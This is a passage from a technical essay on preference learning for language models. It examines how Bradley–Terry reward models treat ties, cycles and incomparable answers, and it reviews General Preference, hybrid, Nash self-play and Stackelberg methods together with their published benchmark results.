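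B's place in the order again depends on which pairs annotators see. If they never compare A+ with B, the model gives B the same score as A and predicts that A+ beats B 90% of the time. If they never compare A with B, the model gives B the same score as A+ and predicts that B beats A 90% of the time.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest a check that could catch such cases. They show that the Bradley–Terry model fits if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two separate sources. They warn that the model may be wrong for data in which someone made the better answer by editing the worse one, as with A+ and A.

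### Dropping ties or splitting them at random

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining votes and scores log 3, or 1.10, above B. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, A wins 60% and the gap is only 0.41. Using a formula that gives ties their own probability doesn't settle which gap is right, because Davidson's implies 1.10 and Rao and Kupper's implies 0.67. Once the ties are dropped, the score is the same whether 60% of annotators saw no difference or all of them had a preference and three-quarters chose A.

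Dropping ties distorts the scores most when nearly everyone ties a pair, because it removes the evidence that the two answers are close. Suppose annotators always tie A with B, but A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Without the ties, the model scores A 1.79 above B and predicts that A would beat B 86% of the time. If ties count as half-wins and every pair is compared equally often, the score gap shrinks to 0.44.

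Comparisons of close answers are also the most useful for measuring gaps. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one comparison gives about a gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins. An evenly matched pair gives almost three times as much information as a pair in which one answer wins 90% of the time. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) also recommends comparing answers that are relatively close in quality, because small errors in predicted probabilities become large errors in the scores when one answer nearly always wins.

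Dropping ties also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons on factual questions, 60% of them ties, and 1,000 on requests for advice, 20% of them ties. After the developer drops the ties, 400 factual and 800 advice comparisons remain, so the factual share falls from a half to a third. A similar shift could happen with arena votes, where draws were more common on easy and objective queries. The reward model then learns mostly from prompts with clear winners, although the language model must answer the others too.

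Picking the winner of a tie at random keeps the mix of prompts and, over many votes, has the same effect as counting the tie as half a win for each answer. But most answers appear in only one comparison. A half-win trains the model to make the two scores equal, while a random label trains it to push them as far apart as it can. A large reward model can memorise these random labels and cannot distinguish them from real preferences.

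### Why average win rates set the order

When all pairs are equally common, the fitted order in all these examples matches the order of the answers' average win rates. In the last fit with A+, these rates are 70% for A+, 50% for B and 30% for A. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this always happens, and therefore that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count.

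To prove this, we can imagine comparing each answer with itself too, which adds half a win to both sides of its equation. The left side is then the same sum over the same opponents for every answer, and it increases with the answer's own score. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each answer that can take any value. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses the last assumption. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one answer's score may change the scores of similar answers, and the resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by Borda count.

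The Borda count is known to be sensitive to near-copies of an answer. In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, all three answers have an average win rate of 50%. Suppose the dataset also includes a paraphrase of C, which ties with C and does just as well as C against A and B. B now has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that it usually loses to. B's average rises to 56%, A's falls to 44%, and C's stays at 50%. The three-way tie becomes the order B, C, A, although nobody's preferences have changed. The same thing happens without a paraphrase if the language model writes C twice as often as the other answers. Schiffer and Zhang (2025) argue that a reward model should be robust to such near-duplicates, since datasets are not balanced in the answers they include. Similarly, when a leaderboard compares every model with one baseline, the ranking can depend on the choice of baseline.

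Average win rates also hide disagreement. Suppose half of the annotators rank the frank answer first and the gentle one last, the other half do the reverse, and everyone ranks a bland answer second. Every pair splits evenly, so all three answers get the same score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of averaging, as well as deliberate safety training, may explain why some language models' answers feel like a safe average.

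A vote also doesn't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority needs to know about it to work out how to pay. The answer that mentions the grant loses most comparisons and gets the lower score, even if the benefit to the minority far exceeds the inconvenience to everyone else.

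The researchers also tested what happens when one score combines two standards. In half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third model on both halves. They gave all three models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

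| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the helpful model's accuracy but preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Estimating a range of scores for each answer and judging the answer by the bottom of its range reduced that share to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The comparisons therefore still contained the conflict between the two standards, which a single score per answer had hidden.

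### From small gaps to strong tendencies

The errors grow when a developer tunes a language model on the scores. Ideally, the reinforcement learning step multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) calls this an exponential tilt. The odds between two answers change by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores, so when β is small, even a small score gap causes a large change in the odds.

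The following table shows the odds of the first answer over the second after ideal training, if the original model was equally likely to write both:

| Answers | Score gap | People who prefer the first | Odds if β = 1 | Odds if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, never compared | 1.39 | 33% | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| A and C, compared half as often | 0.34 | 33% | 1.4 to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| A+ and B, incomparable | 0.58 | 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 320 to 1 |

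When β is 0.1, the language model almost never writes the gentle answer B, although annotators chose it over each frank answer half the time. In the first row, the model almost never writes the answer that most people prefer to its usual one. If all the scores are equal, as in the fully sampled cycle, training doesn't change the original probabilities. A model that usually wrote A before training will still usually write A, even though two-thirds of people prefer C to A.

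Repeated training has a similar effect to a small β. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) describes a method that trains in rounds and measures drift from the previous round's model instead of the original one. If the scores stay the same and each round reaches its ideal solution, the factors multiply, so ten rounds with β at 1 have the same effect as one round with β at 0.1.

The penalty only limits this process. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models collapse onto a few outputs because they are trained to maximise the average score. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. Training usually stops well before the ideal solution, so the odds in the table show which way training pushes a model and are not forecasts.

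### When standard training follows the majority

The Borda count can pass over a majority winner, as it did in the earlier colour example when it picked red over blue. Standard training would also pick red. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why standard training works so well in practice if it can fail this way.

Their explanation is that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They assume that, for every pair of answers to a prompt, exactly one annotator records a preference. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. Under this assumption, they prove that the fitted scores meet two criteria from social choice theory:

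- **Condorcet consistency:** if one answer beats all the others, it gets the highest score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority preferences form a strict ranking, the scores reproduce it.

With one label per pair, each answer either wins or loses a comparison outright, so its average win rate depends only on how many opponents it beats. Among four answers, one that beats all the others has three wins, and no other answer can have more than two. (If the labels form a perfect ranking, the best-fitting gaps are infinite, so the fit also needs a small penalty on large scores.)

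The assumption requires a label for every pair, which rules out the missing-pair example. Many public datasets have only two answers per prompt, so answers to the same prompt cannot form a cycle. InstructGPT's rankings give every pair one label but also prevent cycles. The theorem is most useful when annotators separately label every pair among several answers.

In the theorem, "majority" also means only a majority of the people who labeled a pair, which may be a single person. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. If a different randomly chosen person labels each pair, A wins both with a probability of 36%. The other 64% of the time, scores that match the labels contradict the population's majority preference on at least one pair.

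Pareto optimality and majority consistency also fail under the same assumption. Pareto optimality is the unanimity condition from Arrow's theorem. When three labels, one for each pair of answers, form a cycle, all three answers get the same score, although the only person who compared A with B preferred A. Majority consistency requires an answer that most people rank first to come first, but it is not well defined if people's preferences may be cyclic, because some people then have no first choice.

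Xiao and colleagues propose replacing multiple labels for a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. Training then ranks answers by the number of opponents they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats two opponents, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first. If every annotator ranks all the answers, this method meets all four criteria. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, a cycle of three answers still gives three equal scores, and the method needs more annotators.

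This theory does not cover ties or incomparability. Xiao and colleagues assume strict preferences and say that ties can be resolved arbitrarily. In the case of A+, A and B, suppose A+ beats A in the data and a coin toss decides each of B's two comparisons. B is then equally likely to come first, come last, come between A+ and A, or form a cycle with them.

### The case for keeping one score

A reward model can rank 100 answers by scoring each one once, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,950 judgments. It can also score answers that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset has only half as many comparisons as answers, far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. A reward model avoids this problem by computing scores from features of the text, so a comparison of two condolence messages can help it score a third.

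Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities, because it only has to put answers in the right order. This assumes that a right order exists. The argument is good when a system writes several answers and returns the highest-scoring one, but weaker for reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the size of the gap between scores determines how often the language model gives each answer.

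A single score also averages out noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by their average worth if the noise in people's judgments is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. That distribution doesn't have to be the one the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The best evidence for this advantage comes from predicting votes. Tang, Wang and Jin tested eight datasets, including 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, and rejected the Bradley–Terry model for all of them. They compared Elo, which keeps one score per model, with two methods that can represent cycles, one that gave each model several numbers and one that recorded a separate win rate for every pair. On the arena votes, Elo's average loss when predicting the next result was 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 and 0.6619 for the other methods and 0.693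 for coin flips. Elo also predicted better than both on tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft. It did worse on Hearthstone, a card game for which the data covered 62,000 games among only 27 types of deck.

The researchers explain these results as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A single score can never fit a cycle, but it takes little data to learn. By comparison, 129 models form 8,256 pairs, each with its own win rate to estimate, and many pairs may have few votes. In simulations, Elo did best when each player had few games, and the more flexible methods could do better when data were plentiful. The arena result doesn't apply directly to reward models, because a neural network that predicts the winner of each pair can also apply what it learns from some answers to others.

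More data helps a single score only if it covers the right comparisons. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that scores can be unstable when few comparisons link the items. Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82.2% right. The one trained on SHP, another general dataset, got 78.4%, and the two trained on datasets with many safety comparisons got 74.0% and 74.8%. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the labels could not contain cycles, and the test does not show how well a single score works when judgments form cycles.

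A wrong order can still have a good answer at the top. If every answer has its own freely fitted score, an answer that loses a majority vote to every other answer can never come first, whichever pairs annotators compare. If it did, it would have a predicted chance of at least 50% in every comparison, so its predicted wins would exceed its actual wins, but the best fit requires the two to be equal. For the same reason, an answer that wins a majority vote against every other answer can never come last. In the example with incomparable answers, the score puts A+ first, and no answer beats A+. The order wrongly places the gentle answer below A+ and above A, since annotators could not rank it against either. These errors do little harm if the system needs one good answer, but they do more if some owners need comfort and the system has learned to give every owner the frank answer.

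## Preference models that keep cycles

A reward model gives each answer a single score without comparing it to other answers. A pairwise preference model predicts the winner of each pair without needing those scores, so it can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The simplest preference model that can keep cycles takes the prompt and both answers as a single text and outputs the probability that the first answer wins. For example, an annotator might pick the more accurate of two medical answers when the gap in accuracy is large, and the clearer one when it is small. The model can follow this rule because it can compare the two answers' accuracy, whereas a model that reads only one answer can't determine whether accuracy or clarity should decide, because that depends on the other answer.

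A model that reads answers in pairs needs more computation than a reward model. For 100 answers, it has to read all 4,950 pairs, whereas a reward model reads each answer once. The pairwise model can also have position bias, as judge models do. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, shuffling the order of the answers during training reduces this bias but leaves a large effect. Averaging the results from both orders removes it but doubles the computation.

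### Answers as vectors

The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced, reads each answer only once and turns it into a vector, a short list of numbers. A simple formula then compares any two vectors. With two numbers per answer, it is

$$s(A,B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(A,B)}}$$

Swapping A and B changes the sign of s but not its size, a property called antisymmetry. The chances that A wins and that B wins therefore add up to 100%, and an answer has a 50% chance of beating itself.

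If both vectors have length 1, s is the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. Each answer therefore beats everything in the half-circle that lies anticlockwise from it. Three vectors 120 degrees apart give a game of rock, paper, scissors. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87). Then

$$s(A,B) = (1)(0.87) - (0)(-0.5) = 0.87$$
$$s(B,C) = (-0.5)(-0.87) - (0.87)(-0.5) = 0.87$$
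$$s(C,A) = (-0.5)(0) - (-0.87)(1) = 0.87$$

Each answer beats the next 70% of the time. Multiplying the products by 0.8 would lower this to two-thirds, the majority in the earlier examples. The model computes a multiplier like this from the prompt, so it can predict strong preferences for one prompt and weak ones for another.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second number is 1 for every answer, so the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, the difference between two scores. With longer vectors, the model applies the formula to the numbers two at a time and adds the results. Vectors with 2k numbers can provably reproduce any table of preferences among k answers. In practice, the vectors had between two and eight numbers. The model still has to compare every pair of vectors, but this takes almost no computation compared with reading the answers.

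### Adding a score back

Two numbers per answer can't represent some common patterns. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider three answers that form a cycle and a fourth, D, that beats them all. D might be a correct medical answer and the other three muddled ones. For D to win every comparison, the other three must lie in the half-circle anticlockwise from D. But answers within one half-circle can be ranked in order, so they can't form a cycle.

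Four numbers are enough, because two can represent the cycle and the other two D's advantage. Huang and colleagues also argue that vectors of any fixed length can't represent some cycles together with a winner like D. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it repeats the same cycle in every pair of numbers. Storing the cycle in one pair would leave the others free to represent D's advantage.

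Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each answer both a score and a vector:

$$s(A,B) = \underbrace{r(A) - r(B)}_{\text{score part}} + \underbrace{a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1}_{\text{cyclic part}}$$

This uses the same idea as the Hodge decomposition, which splits a table of margins into scores and cycles. Suppose D has a score of 2, the three answers in the cycle have scores of 0, and all vectors have length 1. The cyclic part then lies between −1 and 1, so D beats each of the others at least 73% of the time, and the cycle among those three remains.

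Both groups tested their models on cycles they had constructed from UltraFeedback's ratings by switching between qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The General Preference Model got 100% of the preferences right on all four sets of cycles, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. A reward model that scores each response can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so 63% is close to the 67% limit. The researchers trained for 50 passes through a few hundred examples and did not make clear how much the test pairs differed from the training pairs. The result shows that the General Preference Model can store cycles, but it is weaker evidence that the model can predict new ones.

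Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that was better than the other three on every quality used. Accuracy rose in two stages as the models learned first the three comparisons with the best answer and then the cycle among the other three. The first stage gave 75% accuracy, with guesses on the remaining comparisons. The hybrid model finished this stage sooner than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. The General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle when it used only two numbers per answer.

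### How much of the gain comes from cycles

Both groups also trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues added RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to find the best of four answers instead of two. The table gives the percentage correct, using the best vector length for each model:

| Test and source | Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference | Hybrid |
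|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | not tested |
| RewardBench, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | not tested |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
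| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The General Preference Model's largest gain, 7.4 points, shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues trained their own Bradley–Terry model on Gemma. Their model scored five points higher than the original baseline, so most of the original gain seems to come from a weak baseline.

The remaining gain can't come from cycles in the test questions, because there are none. Two answers can't form a cycle, and neither can a ranking that puts correct answers above wrong ones. Cycles in the training data could still contribute indirectly, if a reward model uses capacity trying to fit them. But neither group measured how many cycles the training data contained, and if each prompt had only two answers, there were none.

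Design choices have effects of about the same size. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports scores from 90.2% to 91.9% for 16 versions of its Llama model, which differ in vector length and two technical settings. Three of them score below the Bradley–Terry baseline. When Huang and colleagues removed the requirement that vectors have length 1 from one of their Llama models, its RewardBench 2 score rose from 70.7% to 71.3%, higher than the score of their best complete model.

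They also cite the hybrid model's results on questions with several equally correct answers as evidence that it handles ties well. With Llama, it got 74.5% of these right, while both rivals got 73.5%. All the reported percentages on this part of the benchmark are consistent with a total of 102 questions, so the hybrid model leads by one question.

The "cyclic" part of the hybrid model may not be purely cyclic, because it contributes nothing to an overall ranking only if its vectors average to zero. In a trained Gemma model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is large for vectors of length 1. Answers on one side of the circle then tend to beat the average answer, so the vectors also carry part of the ranking.

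The evidence therefore supports a small gain from the new designs, mainly with Gemma, but does not show that any of it comes from cycles in human judgments. A fairer comparison would give a reward model vectors of the same length and let a small network turn each vector into one score. This model would have similar capacity but could not represent a cycle. If the General Preference Model still did better on human comparisons where cycles had persisted over several repetitions, the advantage would probably come from the cycles.

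### A policy that no rival beats

When a preference model predicts a cycle, a system cannot simply look for the highest-scoring answer. It can instead choose among answers at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives each answer a probability, so every language model is a policy.

To compare two policies, we can draw an answer from each and ask which one people prefer. A policy π* is a Nash equilibrium if it wins at least half of these comparisons, on average, against every rival:

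$$P(\pi^* \text{ beats } \pi) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

The name comes from game theory, where two players each choose a policy and try to win. Because both players have the same options, an equilibrium policy always exists when the number of answers is finite. Researchers also call it a von Neumann winner or a minimax winner, and voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, the term used in the title of *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer.

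When two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the equilibrium policy gives each answer one-third of the time. Against a rival that always gives A, this policy ties when it gives A, wins one-third of the time when it gives B and wins two-thirds of the time when it gives C. Counting a tie as half a win, its average win rate is (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2. The same holds against B and C, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

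The probabilities change if the majorities are unequal, as in the earlier Condorcet cycle where A beats B with 60%, B beats C with 85% and C beats A with 55%. In any three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| Answer | Contest between the other two | Points above 50% | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B over C | 35 | 70% |
| B | C over A | 5 | 10% |
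| C | A over B | 10 | 20% |

Against a rival that always gives A, this policy wins 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.55, which is again exactly half. B has the highest average win rate, at 62.5%, because it beats C so heavily. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score, therefore ranks B first when fitted to data in which every pair is equally common. The equilibrium policy, however, rarely gives B, because A beats B by a clear margin and loses only narrowly to C.

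The equilibrium also handles near-copies better than average win rates do. Adding a paraphrase of C that performs just as well to the dataset leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged and divides C's probability between C and the paraphrase. Any division is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that this is typical of preference games.

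The exact probabilities depend on how one measures a win. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a training method that uses log odds instead of win rates, so lopsided contests count for more. With log odds, the probabilities for A, B and C in the unequal cycle would be about 74%, 9% and 17%.

### Nash learning and self-play

Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, the developers first fit a preference model to the comparisons and then search for the equilibrium of its predictions. Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, so the search usually works by self-play, in which the language model competes with its own answers:

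1. The current language model writes several answers to each prompt, often five.
2. The preference model compares the answers with each other. An answer's reward is its average chance of beating the others.
3. Training raises the probability of answers with high rewards and lowers the rest, while limiting how far the model moves in one round.
4. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

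Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards depend on what the language model currently writes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, and the model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 43% and C 57%, so training makes C more common and B rarer. But as C becomes more common, B wins more often and its reward rises.

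The probabilities can circle around the equilibrium this way without settling. For many of these algorithms, the mathematical guarantee covers only the average of the models from all rounds. To use that average, a developer would have to store every model and pick one at random for each prompt. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* notes that this takes enormous resources and argues that the final model should itself be close to an equilibrium.

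A penalty for drifting from the original language model helps the process settle, but it also shifts the equilibrium. If the original model mostly wrote A, the new equilibrium gives A more than a third of the time. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, however, that learning can become exponentially less efficient as the penalty shrinks, because the standard method may not try enough different answers. The paper proposes a method that avoids this exponential loss of efficiency by deliberately exploring.

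### What self-play has achieved

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used self-play to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with rewards from either a Bradley–Terry model or a General Preference Model. It tested two training methods and two sizes of preference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and reported three rounds of each combination. Training with the General Preference Model gave higher win rates in all 12 comparisons, but also longer answers, which judge models tend to favour. After a statistical correction for length, its win rates were lower in 10 of the 12.

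The researchers suggest that the vectors may better capture the value of thorough answers. That would explain the longer answers, but a preference model that overrates length would also produce them.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their hybrid model. The table shows results after three rounds, with AlpacaEval wins corrected for length:

| Source of rewards | AlpacaEval, Gemma 2B | AlpacaEval, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Gemma 2B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B |
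|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid with changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The preference models were built on Gemma and Llama, and the language model being trained was always a Llama model. The hybrid leads Bradley–Terry by several points with the small preference model, but in most cases by only about a point with the larger one, perhaps because a stronger base model can represent preferences better with a single score.

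The last row is also weak evidence for the value of cycles. Its method changes the weights each round, from 2 for the score part and 0 for the cyclic part in the first round to about 1.58 and 0.42 in the third and last. The best results therefore came from rewards that gave the cyclic part less weight than the score part in every round. With the Llama preference model, keeping both weights at 1 gave 40.6% on AlpacaEval, and starting with the cyclic part gave 38.7%. Huang and colleagues explain this as the benefit of learning general quality before finer points. The results would also make sense if the cyclic part were mostly noise.

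*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o added one. GPT-4o then scored all six from 0 to 6. The researchers kept pairs of answers whose scores clearly differed and trained the model on them with ordinary direct preference optimization.

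The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. Training once on a fixed set of pairs gave 37.0% and 7.1%. These are large improvements, but each configuration had only one run, and GPT-4o was the teacher, opponent and judge. Mistral's answers also became more than five times as long. In separate runs with Llama, leaving out GPT-4o's answers or the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points.

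None of this improvement depends on cycles. The theory behind Direct Nash Optimization uses general preferences, but the practical version rates each answer, and ratings always form an order. Tsai and colleagues state that the theory's guarantees do not apply to the practical method. Their results are better evidence for training on fresh answers, with help from a stronger model, than for seeking an equilibrium.

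### Randomizing and the individual user

A policy that no rival beats on average may still suit few of its users. In the unequal cycle, 45% of people like A best, 40% like B best and 15% like C best. The equilibrium gives a randomly chosen person their favourite answer 38.5% of the time (0.45 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.2), while always giving A would do so 45% of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* adds that randomness is undesirable where users need consistent, reliable answers, such as for medical advice.

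One defence of the equilibrium is that any fixed answer would lose a majority vote to another one. Randomizing can also be fairer. If the three groups are equal in size, each gets its favourite a third of the time, whereas a fixed answer favours the same group every time. The fairness argument is good when many people share one system and nobody knows which group a user belongs to, but randomizing does little to help a person who asks one question and gets the answer they like least.

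The Stackelberg approach replaces the random choice with two moves. One policy, the Leader, gives an answer, and a second policy, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to improve on it. Because the Follower will respond, the Leader does best by giving the answer with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. In the unequal cycle, that rate is 45% for A, 40% for B and 15% for C, so the Leader gives A. The Follower responds to A with C, and if it then has to improve on C, it gives B. A user who keeps asking for alternatives therefore sees all three answers in three steps, whereas independent draws from the equilibrium would take about 12 on average.

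In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the Follower beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and Nash learning, and the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The Follower had the advantage of reading another answer before writing its own. The approach also assumes users will ask again, and it doesn't identify which answer a particular user wants.

### When the preference model is wrong

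A model that can represent cycles can also produce cycles that are only errors. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), Formenti, Agrawal and Garg illustrate this with a case where each of K answers has a single score, and these scores determine the true preferences. Annotators label every pair equally often. One method estimates the preference for each pair separately, and the other estimates each answer's score from all of its comparisons. The first method's guaranteed error bound is larger than the second's by a factor that grows roughly with √K. With 100 answers and 95% confidence, the first bound is about six times as large.

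This example is harsher than real training, because the General Preference Model also learns from similar answers. But it shows the same trade-off that gave Elo a slight advantage on the arena votes. Errors matter more once a language model is trained to win the preference model's comparisons, because it will find answers that the preference model overrates.

An equilibrium is also hard to check. One rival that beats a policy more than half the time is enough to show that the policy is not an equilibrium, but to confirm that it is, a developer would have to rule out every such rival, including policies that write answers nobody has seen. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare a model with fixed opponents, so a rising score does not show that the model is nearing an equilibrium. A policy that no rival beats according to the preference model may still lose when people judge.

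Formenti and colleagues use a Stackelberg game to look for the preference model's mistakes. They trained five preference models, with an architecture based on the General Preference Model, on separate parts of UltraFeedback. A language model had relabelled the comparisons, and its labels were treated as correct. The five models' average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of new comparisons. The error rate was 40.6% on the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most, so disagreement helps identify likely errors.

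They then trained a Leader to write answers that cause little disagreement, and a Follower to write alternatives that cause as much as possible. Disagreement exceeded a high threshold in 33.7% of comparisons after training, up from 10.0% before. The share of comparisons that exceeded the threshold and also fooled the preference models rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

Despite these gains, only 29.7% of the trained pair's high-disagreement comparisons were errors, while the figures for the untrained models imply a rate of about 44%. The untrained models also had a higher overall error rate, at 34.3% against 19.4%. If generating answers is cheap and human labels are expensive, a developer might find more errors per label by generating many ordinary answers and checking those with the most disagreement. Formenti and colleagues used small language models and no human judges, and they have not yet tested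 whether retraining on the errors makes a preference model more reliable.

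## Reward learning with an incomparable label

A pairwise preference model can represent a cycle, but it predicts only how often each answer wins. If annotators split evenly between the frank and gentle answers to the grieving dog owner, the model gives each a 50% chance of winning, as it would for two equally good answers. To distinguish these cases, a developer needs a separate label for incomparability and a model that predicts when annotators will use it.

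### Several utilities instead of one

Economists represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions, each of which gives every option a number. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, define such a representation as a set U of functions for which

$$A \text{ is at least as good as } B \text{ exactly when } u(A) \ge u(B) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

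If A and B have the same number on every utility, they are equally good. If A is at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one, A is better. If A is higher on one utility and B on another, they are incomparable.

Suppose an annotator judges four answers to the dog owner on two qualities. F is the frank answer, F+ is an improved version of it, G is the gentle answer and S consists of stock phrases.

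| Answer | Information | Comfort | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| F+ | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| G | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| F | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 2 |

F+ is better than F on both qualities, and F+, F and G are all better than S. G is incomparable with both F and F+, which is the pattern used in the small-improvement test. Ranking by the sum of the two qualities matches every preference the annotator has, but it also puts F+ above G and G above F, two pairs in which the annotator has no preference.

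Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that utility without completeness might have many dimensions, but they did not develop the idea. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory without assuming completeness, looking for a single utility that agrees with every preference a person has, as the sum does here. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, instead used a vector of utilities for preferences that are not too incomplete. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extended this approach to lotteries. The incomplete ranking can be recovered from a full set of utilities but not from Aumann's single utility, as noted in a 2002 draft of that paper.

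Besides transitivity, their theorem has two main assumptions, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. Independence means that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C. McCarthy and colleagues show that some very large spaces of options also need stronger conditions than the usual form of continuity. Lotteries over finitely many texts do not need these conditions, because the texts can be numbered one by one.

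A person's preferences over all lotteries also determine the set of utilities, except for changes that do not affect any verdict. One such change is adding the average of information and comfort as a third utility, because an answer that is better on both is also better on their average. Others are multiplying a utility by a positive number and adding a constant to it.

### What several utilities can and cannot represent

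According to *Partial representations of orderings* (2024), every incomplete but transitive ranking can be represented by several utilities, and every ranking that can be represented this way is transitive. The approach therefore cannot represent cycles. If A scores at least as high as B on every utility, and B at least as high as C, then A scores at least as high as C on every utility.

A reward model has a fixed number of outputs, which restricts it more than it may seem. Evren and Ok (2011) found in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that the conditions for a representation are surprisingly weak unless the set of utilities has to be finite. The number of utilities can matter even for a few answers. Suppose three short answers about a dog's health each cover a different topic (diet, exercise or medicine) and three longer answers each cover a different pair of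 these topics. A longer answer is better than a short one if it covers the short one's topic, but the diet answer is incomparable with the one on exercise and medicine.

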